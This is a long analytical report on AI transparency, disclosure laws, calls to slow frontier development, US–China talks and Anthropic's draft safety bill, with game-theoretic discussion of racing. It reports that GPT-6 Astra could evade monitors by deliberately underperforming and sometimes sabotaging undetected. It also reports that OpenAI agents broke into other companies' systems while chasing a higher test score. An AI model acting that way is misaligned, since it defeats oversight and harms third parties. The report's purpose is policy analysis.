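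The report still left out the size of the training run, which a reader needs to judge the danger, because the figure was commercially sensitive to OpenAI. The faulty grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts that GPT-5.4 Thinking made in the affected training. If the model had mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of those attempts and lost reward each time, that would be only 15 attempts in every million, but in a large enough run it might still have taught the model not to mention such goals. The reviewer found the report reasonable for a reader who trusted OpenAI and "absolutely not convincing" for one who suspected it of selecting its evidence.

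The request faced its biggest test in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Shortly before, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* had reported that a new technique improved the model but made less of its reasoning visible. Kahn's *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses* (2026) identifies the technique as recurrent depth, which runs the model's internal state through some of the same layers repeatedly, so the model can take more steps before it has to write anything. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who co-wrote the joint paper, called the signs "extremely concerning", according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

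Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and another of the paper's authors, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, he said the number of steps Astra could take without writing was not much larger than for GPT-4. If rivals wrongly believed that OpenAI had given up on readable reasoning, they might give it up too, so in this case disclosing more was the remedy.

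OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) did what the joint paper had asked and reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

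*Astra is hard to monitor* reports that OpenAI attributed the decline to Astra's greater capabilities and denied that recurrent depth had caused it, an explanation it describes as even more worrying. If OpenAI's explanation is correct, a promise to avoid certain designs would not have kept the reasoning readable. The joint paper got developers to report the problem, but there is little sign that it made anyone give up a more capable model.

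Any such restraint would be easier to sustain if rivals could check it. Redwood Research has proposed that companies disclose how much hidden reasoning their designs allow. Its paper *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* sets out a measure based on work at Google DeepMind. The measure estimates how many steps a model can take in sequence without writing them down. Competitors would learn something about a design from this single number, but much less than from the design itself.

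### What the law makes companies publish

Disclosure laws in California, New York and the European Union cover the risks of a company's models and its plans for managing them. None requires a company to publish a safety method it has invented.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. The state's emergency office also receives two kinds of filing that the public does not see: reports of serious safety incidents, normally due within 15 days, and regular summaries of the risks from models that a company uses only internally.

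A company may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. The stated reason can help readers distinguish redactions made for safety or security from those made for commercial reasons. But the company writes that reason itself, and "trade secret" could easily cover something as important as the size of OpenAI's training run. The companies also redact documents that no law requires, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence in November 2026.

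New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. From 1 January 2027, it will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. Like California's law, it will let them remove trade secrets from what they publish.

The European Union's regulator receives more information about AI models than the public does. The duties in the EU's AI Act for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Most leading developers, including OpenAI, follow a code of practice that details these duties, though Meta refused to sign it in 2025. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their riskiest models by the time it goes on the market. As TNW notes, the report covers tests, safeguards and the findings of external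 evaluators, and includes five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant test. Random selection makes it harder for a company to pick the examples that suit it best, as it can in its own papers.

The public is entitled only to a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The company may leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Officials in Brussels may therefore be able to judge whether a company had a good reason to keep something from the public, but outside researchers who could have used it may never learn that it exists.

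## Public calls to slow down, 2023–2026

Disclosure laws require AI companies to describe some of the risks of their models but do not limit how fast they build new ones. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and eventually the companies' own leaders have publicly asked for a slower pace. Two American non-profits, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), organised the four best-known statements. The appeal with the clearest results came in September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic, one of the companies competing in the race, called on developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly.

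### From a six-month pause to a ban

In an open letter dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted a pause that included every key developer and that outsiders could verify, and it asked governments to impose one if the companies did not agree quickly. Early signers included AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

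No leading developer paused. Musk had incorporated xAI, a new competitor, earlier that month. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, but that was probably its schedule anyway. Two MIT students, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, interviewed early signers and found that many worried less about extinction than about the pace of competition between companies such as Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, so the letter's text was an imperfect guide to what its signers believed.

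In May 2023 CAIS published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, as did the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and several hundred other researchers and public figures. The statement did not call for a pause, a law or a deadline, so the executives could sign it without changing anything they did. They and the heads of the other leading laboratories had not signed the March letter, which asked for specific action.

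Governments did more than companies in the months that followed. In July 2023 seven developers made voluntary commitments at the White House on testing and security. In October President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and in November 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England. ChatGPT had already alarmed many officials, so they might have done much of this without the two statements. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

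In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. Its new statement soon had more than 100,000 signers, including Hinton, Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and Prince Harry. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign, and no government adopted the ban. In December Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws in court.

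Polls suggested that many Americans agreed with the campaigners. In April 2023, YouGov found that 69% of American adults supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In a poll of 2,000 adults that the Future of Life Institute released with its 2025 statement, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. Only 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. Campaigners commissioned the second poll, and neither poll asked people what they would give up for a slower pace. Politicians can usually ignore support like this until people care enough to change their vote.

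### What a public call can do that a private one cannot

In the two-company game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, each company takes care only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein used a puzzle called the electronic mail game to show why a private message may not be enough to reassure them both.

Suppose company A discovers a danger and writes to company B to propose that both slow down. B will rush unless it hears from A. Each message has a 10% chance of getting lost, and each company automatically confirms every message it receives. If A gets no confirmation, either its own message was lost, which had a 10% chance, or B's reply was, which had a 9% chance (10% of the remaining 90%). The first is slightly more likely, at 10/19 or 53%, so A expects B to rush and rushes too. If B has received the proposal but no confirmation of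 its reply, it reasons about A in the same way. The same reasoning applies after any number of confirmations, so the two companies never slow down, although both know about the danger and would prefer to.

Real executives would probably trust each other after a confirmation or two, but they have similar doubts about things besides lost email, such as whether the other company's board has heard of the proposal and supports it. A public announcement removes many of these doubts at once, because each company can see that the others have heard it and that they know everyone else has too. Game theorists call such information common knowledge.

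Making a promise public can also give a company more reason to keep it. Suppose that rushing alone is worth 4 instead of 2, so that each company does better by rushing whatever its rival does. If the first company to break its public promise loses staff, customers and political goodwill worth 1.5, then rushing alone is worth only 2.5, and the company does better to keep its promise and get 3. If the loss is only 0.5, breaking the promise is worth 3.5 and the promise is not credible. A company that breaks a private promise may lose nothing, because the people who would have punished it never knew about the promise.

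Antitrust law gives companies another reason to speak in public. American law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and a joint promise to delay better products could look like such an agreement. According to an article in Lawfare, real and perceived uncertainty about the law discourages AI laboratories from working together on safety. The versions of *Coordinated Pausing* in which developers agree to stop together face the same problem. A company that announces its own slowdown has made no agreement with anyone. American courts also generally protect competitors who jointly ask the government for a rule that binds them all. Public statements still carry some legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a producer of newspaper inserts, of inviting a rival to collude through remarks its chief executive made on a public call with analysts.

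A company can avoid slowing down alone by making its promise conditional. Lawfare quotes a market-leading developer as saying "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did so too. Two such offers could be enough to start a slowdown, but only if the companies agree on what counts as verification. Until they agree, each can keep its offer open without slowing down.

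### Amodei's essay of September 2026

Several events made such offers more urgent in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that OpenAI paused its model training because of it.

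On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", as Fortune (2026) reported. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to help build the tools to verify and enforce a slowdown in AI development in case one ever became necessary. Unlike the signers of the March 2023 letter, they did not ask anyone to stop yet. Building the tools early is sensible because an agreement that takes a year to prepare is little use in an emergency.

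Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in posts on X that reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Two Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

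Four days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which he gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He thought that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

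He proposed three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, permanent access like that of its own employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
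- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step on its own. Amodei compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. He wanted developers to start on voluntary standards together without waiting for new laws, and expected this to go better if evaluators could confirm what each company was doing. But he also wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

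The essay was less strict than the 2023 letter. "Pacing" did not mean stopping training or technical progress, and Amodei gave no maximum speed. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that by 2026 researchers had so much to learn from existing models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

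This is a good answer to the question of what researchers would do with the time. It is a weaker argument against having tried in 2023, when there were fewer competitors to persuade and companies could have begun testing ways to verify a slowdown. A slower pace also helps only if safety research continues at its old speed while capabilities slow down, because a company that did less of both would reach the same point later and no better prepared.

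### Supporters and opponents

Altman agreed the same day that developers should pace frontier development, and said OpenAI would also bring in evaluators with employee-like access. Musk, whose company was by then called SpaceXAI, agreed too. But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he expected research to continue at the same speed while companies kept some new capabilities from the public. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis also supported the essay.

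Musk's version could make coordination harder. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, a firm is more tempted to cheat the longer it can use a new AI model internally before rivals find out. If companies delay releases but not research, that period gets longer. The public would be safer from misuse of the unreleased models, but competitors would know less about each other's progress.

OpenAI acted on its support for a slowdown, at least for a time. Altman told Fortune that he would delay the company's public offering until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Later that month, the company said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models and had talked with Anthropic, Google and others about pausing development, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026).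 It still went ahead with a major launch, GPT-6 Astra, in September.

President Trump rejected the appeal. "Whoever wins AI, wins", he told reporters, and he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 14 September he phoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference, and called the warnings a hoax. Financial Express' *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’* (2026) reported that AI shares fell around the world that day. The fall suggests that some investors expected the calls for a slowdown to cost companies money, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that those calls were merely advertising.

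Huang told CBS News that the United States should go "as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else", though he added that Nvidia would never deliver anything unsafe (The Free Press Journal, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*). In August he had advised laboratories to pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). Nvidia sells chips to the companies in the race, so a slowdown could reduce its sales. The public quarrel may also have led him to take a firmer position than he would have taken in private.

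David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down, and to stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission. He also pointed out that they faced enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, so their motives might not be purely altruistic. He was right that any company can slow down by itself, but one that does so while its rivals continue gets the worst outcome in the two-company game. His encouragement also does not protect companies from an antitrust case if they agree to slow down together.

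A public refusal creates common knowledge, as a public promise does. By mid-September every developer knew that the president opposed a slowdown, and that its rivals knew it too. House Speaker Mike Johnson had also said that rushing to regulate would lose the race to China. These statements gave people less reason to hope that Washington would soon punish a company that defected from a slowdown.

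### What had changed by December

The White House went further than Trump's posts had suggested. At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the accord also recommended measures similar to embedding evaluators, and the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The September appeals may have contributed to the accord, but Trump also had his own reasons to prefer a voluntary arrangement, since he wanted to avoid regulation.

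Anthropic announced in October that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly question those redactions without revealing what they cover. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

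Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

- At the lowest, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing a chapter of a risk report on these terms.
- In the middle, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may publicly dispute.
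- At the highest, which so far only METR has, they have employee-like access and similar rights to publish.

Even METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. The architecture matters because it can affect how readable a model's reasoning is, as the dispute over GPT-6 Astra showed. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators, and experts cited by CNA worry about their independence. A company is unlikely to invite its harshest critics, although it would gain more trust by doing so.

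In September, Amodei had not proposed a numerical limit on the pace of development, so the evaluators had none to check. In a separate study reported by KSL, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Without such a limit, an evaluator could find that Anthropic was keeping all its pacing commitments while its progress accelerated.

At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, a first limit that it might lengthen later. The company also put off training its next model until January and paused general releases, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

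The effect of a 14-day wait depends on how fast the research is going. If a company needs 60 days to get from one generation of models to the next, the wait extends this to 74 days and lowers the company's speed by 19%, or less if its staff can do useful work with older models in the meantime. But if AI could build its own successor in two days, the same wait would stretch the cycle to 16 days and cut the speed by almost 88%. However fast the research became, the company could not go through more than about 26 generations a year. The rule would therefore slow current development a little and the runaway kind that Amodei fears most a great deal, provided that the company keeps it when it has the most to lose by doing so.

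By early December, Anthropic had not persuaded its rivals to accept the same wait, and the developers had announced no common limit on progress. In his second essay, Amodei proposed a law with such limits, risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and measures to pace frontier development. Three months after his first essay, the evaluators were the part of his plan closest to completion, and they are also the part that slows a developer least.

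### How talk of a race can feed it

A public warning can make competition worse by changing what each side expects of the other. Suppose a government's payoff is 3 if both sides take care, 2 if it alone rushes, 1 if both rush and 0 if only its rival rushes. If it puts the chance of its rival rushing at 40%, it expects 1.8 from taking care and 1.6 from rushing, so it takes care. If a campaign against the race then convinces it that the chance is 60%, it expects 1.2 from taking care and 1.4 from rushing, so it rushes. If the rival hears the same warning and reasons the same way, both will rush and the warning will come true, even if neither had intended to race.

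Warnings may also make AI look like a prize worth having first. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh added that even without a race, competitive language can crowd out careful discussion of how to develop AI. Politicians who see a technology as a contest to win tend to treat every safeguard as an advantage for the other side.

Some of the replies to the September appeal followed this pattern. Trump and Johnson both responded to a warning about losing control of AI by warning about losing to China. Alberto reports that China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei had asked for international coordination, but he also wanted to limit China's access to chips, and he wrote in his second essay that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as asking China to accept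 second place.

Amodei might reply that he had to say it, because an American slowdown has no chance in Washington if it looks like a gift to China. But that language also makes the proposal less acceptable abroad. In private he could have stressed different points to each government, though each might have found out what he had told the other.

There is little sign that the public appeals started the race between the two countries or made it much worse. The Trump administration had called its AI plan *Winning the Race* in July 2025, over a year before Amodei's essay, and companies had been promoting the idea for longer. There is also no good evidence that any developer sped up because of the essay, though this would be hard to detect because competition and AI's growing contribution to research were already speeding everyone up. The warnings did give opponents a chance to reach a large audience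 with their existing case for racing.

A warning that the other side is about to win leaves its audience little to do except go faster. Campaigners can reduce this danger by describing what they want a rival to do as well as what they fear it will do. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement concentrated on tools for a slowdown, which either country could use.

### The charge of hypocrisy

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, CAIS published a statement saying that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signers accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that it might escape human control, weakening its own safety pledges, and lobbying for regulation that suited it. They asked people to reject what they called Anthropic's reckless attempt to gain power in the name of the greater good. It was the first of the four statements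 to target a single company. It made no specific demand for a pause or a law, and neither did the sentence CAIS published in May 2023.

At least 80 prominent people signed at first, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). The total later passed 1,000. Other signers included two Nobel laureates, the economist Oliver Hart and the physicist Sheldon Glashow, along with Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf and xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin. Some signers wanted faster AI development and others wanted it slower, as Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* notes. They could agree that Anthropic was not living up to its reputation without agreeing on what it should do instead, so it would be hard to turn the coalition into support for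 a particular policy.

The charges had some substance. In February Anthropic had removed from its safety policy a commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. In the documents for its share sale, it described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next, which could give the company an advantage over competitors. Tegmark said Anthropic's leaders warned of extinction in public but told investors that self-improvement was a competitive advantage. CAIS also said the company had tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight.

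The policy advocate Nathan Calvin had made a similar case in October. He listed conduct at odds with Anthropic's message, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied with his own list, which thezvi summarises in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic had supported California's disclosure law and limits on chip exports, delayed its Mythos model, refused to sell to companies based in China and clashed with the Pentagon over how it could use Claude. Amodei also cited strict filters against biological misuse and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund.

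Several of these choices cost Anthropic money, which makes them better evidence of sincerity than an essay. But they don't rebut the main charge, because a company can give up revenue for safety and still speed up the race if it believes everyone will be safer with it in the lead. Nothing on Amodei's list shows that Anthropic would give up the lead.

Amodei defends staying in front with an argument he calls the "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, attracts good candidates because of it, and asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, which makes those companies more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field, but he thinks the record justifies the strategy overall. He thinks a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable, and says Anthropic would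 stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

The embedded evaluators are a good example in Amodei's favour, because Altman promised within hours to adopt them. But they are easy for rivals to copy compared with a delay in training. For the Race to the Top to slow the race, competitors would also have to copy practices that make them lose ground, and market pressure discourages that. If another leading developer adopted the 14-day wait without a law requiring it, that would be strong evidence for Amodei's view. The critics would have been right about Anthropic's priorities if it dropped the wait as soon as a rival caught up.

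Companies can also gain from calling for caution. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight while they needed investors. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of human extinction distracted from existing harms, such as the use of AI in war. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed to its pause in training. Both replies are relevant, but a company that sincerely believes in a danger can still choose the remedy that suits it best.

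*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), gives a reason such criticism had been rare. According to CAIS, Anthropic's leaders built much of the AI safety field and provide most of its money, so researchers who criticise the company may fear for their funding or careers. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and the sale made those shares far more valuable. CAIS is a party to the dispute, and its claim about who funds the field is hard to verify. But if the claim is even partly right, a lack of criticism from safety groups is poor evidence that a company deserves trust.

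Anthropic went ahead with the sale on 19 November despite the statement, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion in the largest initial share offering ever. Amodei announced the 14-day wait less than two weeks later, but he did not attribute it to the critics, and a rule like that takes time to plan.

Public warnings may do companies more harm in court. On 12 November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, arguing that the companies do not understand or know how to control the systems they are building. Their complaint quotes leading figures from all five acknowledging severe dangers. If such quotations help the groups win, companies will find it harder to warn the public while carrying on as before. They could respond by building AI more carefully, but their lawyers may advise them to stop issuing warnings.

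## Solutions sought in private: talks with Chinese experts and a draft US law

The warnings in the open letters of 2023 were public, so they also reached people who wanted to develop AI faster. That same year, employees of three North American AI companies discussed the dangers of AI with Chinese experts in Geneva without telling the public. In 2026 Anthropic quietly gave congressional offices a draft law on AI safety. Journalists revealed both the talks and the draft.

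### Two meetings in Geneva

The meetings took place in July and October 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian language model developer Cohere sent scientists and policy experts, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*. Despite that title, the big Chinese AI companies were absent. Firstpost (2024) lists Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions on the Chinese side.

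The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that specialises in the Middle East and North Africa, convened the talks. Its founder, Salman Shaikh, said he mainly wanted to draw attention to the risks and opportunities of widespread AI use, according to The Virginia Star's *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (2024). The newsletter Ben's Bites says that White House, British and Chinese officials knew about the meetings, and that Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not attend.

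Almost everything publicly known about the talks comes from a *Financial Times* article of January 2024, which relied on people who attended. Other outlets, including DailyAI and Ben's Bites, retold it, though Ben's Bites put the meetings in the wrong year. The participants worried that AI might spread misinformation and weaken social cohesion, and they discussed investment in safety research and technical cooperation. One of them thought that if this group agreed on standards, it would be "much easier to bring the others along". No published account describes a discussion of a pause, limits on computing power or US restrictions on chip exports. The participants may have avoided these subjects or not mentioned them to the reporter.

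The two sides planned further meetings on technical ways to make AI systems follow the laws and culture of each society. The topic was a sensible choice because they could work on it without agreeing about values. But the research is dual-use, since it could improve censorship in China as well as products in both countries.

There is no public sign that the meetings led to an agreement or changed what any company did, though DailyAI mentions a claim that they helped later dialogues. The meetings attracted employees of frontier developers, which GoodAI's contest had failed to do. But nobody present on the Chinese side could promise that ByteDance, Tencent or Baidu would be careful if the Americans were, and a developer needs that assurance before it slows down.

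### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Diplomats call unofficial talks between experts "Track 2" dialogues. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are a less secret example. Senior scientists from China and the West talk in private, then publish a statement under their own names. The first took place at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, the same month as the second Geneva meeting. Others followed in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025.

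In Beijing, the participants, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, agreed on five "red lines". AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their developers.

Publishing a statement has advantages over the Geneva approach. Outsiders can look for mistakes in it, officials in both countries can see that respected scientists on the other side have endorsed the same words, and a Chinese official can cite the red lines without seeming to accept an American proposal.

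But a statement includes only what every signer will defend in public, and readers cannot tell what the group left out. The wording can also hide disagreement. By 2026 American companies were using AI to help build its successors under human supervision, and they could argue that this supervision met the statement's condition of explicit human approval. Most of the scientists who signed could not stop a training run, and neither government has turned the red lines into law.

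### Contact between governments

The first official US–China talks on AI also took place in Geneva, in May 2024. The American delegation raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions. According to an article from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, the talks made no meaningful progress. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The principle was valuable but did not affect the race to build more capable AI.

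In May 2026 the Trump administration put AI on the agenda for talks with China. In the Carnegie article, Scott Singer supported the decision and thought the timing was much better than in 2024. The newest American models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and he expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon. Either country's models could then cause a catastrophe anywhere. Singer convenes unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, so he was likely to favour dialogue, but the cyberattacks by AI agents that summer strengthened his argument.

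The White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. If an American company's AI agents escaped and broke into a Chinese bank, a quick private message could keep Beijing from mistaking the accident for an attack. The hotline would do less to slow the race, because neither government would have to use it to report that its developers had sped up.

### The case for confidential talks

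The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows why negotiators value secrecy. President Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles. Privately, he also agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, provided that Moscow kept this quiet. If he had offered the trade openly, opponents at home and allies abroad might have accused him of giving in to a threat. But many Americans believed for years that firmness alone had made Khrushchev back down, a dangerous lesson for future crises.

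There are similar reasons to hold talks about AI in private. An American developer might privately admit that its safeguards fail in a certain way, but few companies would say so where customers and attackers could hear. A Chinese expert might explain which form of inspection Beijing could tolerate without appearing to offer it. Either side can also suggest a concession and withdraw it if the other gives nothing in return, whereas the other side tends to treat a public offer as the starting point for its next demand.

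Participants also need protection from accusations at home. The Virginia Star, a conservative news site, wrote that American firms had worked "covertly" with Chinese experts, though the White House had known about the meetings. An engineer who expected a headline like that might not have attended.

However, people who meet in private can easily overlook the interests of those who are absent. Experts from OpenAI and Tsinghua might agree on tests that only a large laboratory can afford, and a smaller developer would have no chance to object. Outsiders also cannot tell whether companies are discussing danger frankly or arranging rules to suit themselves. This problem is more serious when the result is a law that everyone has to obey.

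### The bill that Anthropic sent to Congress

In June 2026 Anthropic published a set of policy proposals called the Advanced AI Framework. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, later said that policymakers had wanted to know what the framework would look like as a bill, so the company shared a draft with a few congressional offices. Zvi quotes him at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October.

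The draft set out a procedure for stopping a dangerous model:

1. Independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine frontier developers and their models. The developer may pay them if the fee does not depend on the result.
2. An evaluator that finds an imminent risk of catastrophe reports it to the department within 72 hours.
3. The department can then ask a federal court in Washington to halt the model's development, release or internal use.
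4. The court can grant the request only if there is a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

The draft also barred every other federal agency and official from suspending a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft overrode state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but left laws on child safety and civil rights in place.

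Anthropic had a recent reason to want a court involved. In June the government had forced it to withdraw its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The company could sincerely want safety rules and still fear giving officials a power they might use against it for political reasons.

### What readers found in the text

Within days, experts compared the draft with the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading companies had offered. He liked its provisions for continuing audits and for auditors' access to information. But he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act in two important respects: the government's power to write detailed rules and to shut down a model in an emergency.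 He also noticed some obvious drafting mistakes.

Bullock's main objection to the audits was that evaluators would not need a licence. A developer choosing between a strict evaluator and a lenient, cheaper one would have a reason to pick the lenient one. After a few such choices, the strict evaluator would have to relax its standards or lose its customers. Careful developers might still choose the strict evaluator, but the law would also apply to less careful ones.

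Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, focused on the court procedure. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the relevant clauses. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would have to weigh the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, users and the public, but the draft did not require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use. The department would also have to show that no milder measure would prevent the disaster.

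These conditions suit an emergency that is clearly about to happen better than a large but uncertain danger. If a model had a 2% chance of escaping control within a year and killing a million people, the expected toll would be 20,000 deaths, but a judge could reasonably decide that the danger was not imminent.

Calvin thought the draft would leave the public less protected than existing law, because it would also stop states and their courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Nate Soares of MIRI concluded that it would make dangerous development harder to block. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, compared the draft with Anthropic's June framework, which had said that Congress should not override state law without a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Zvi reports in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory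 Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that Bores found the draft weaker than the framework and, in places, weaker than existing state laws.

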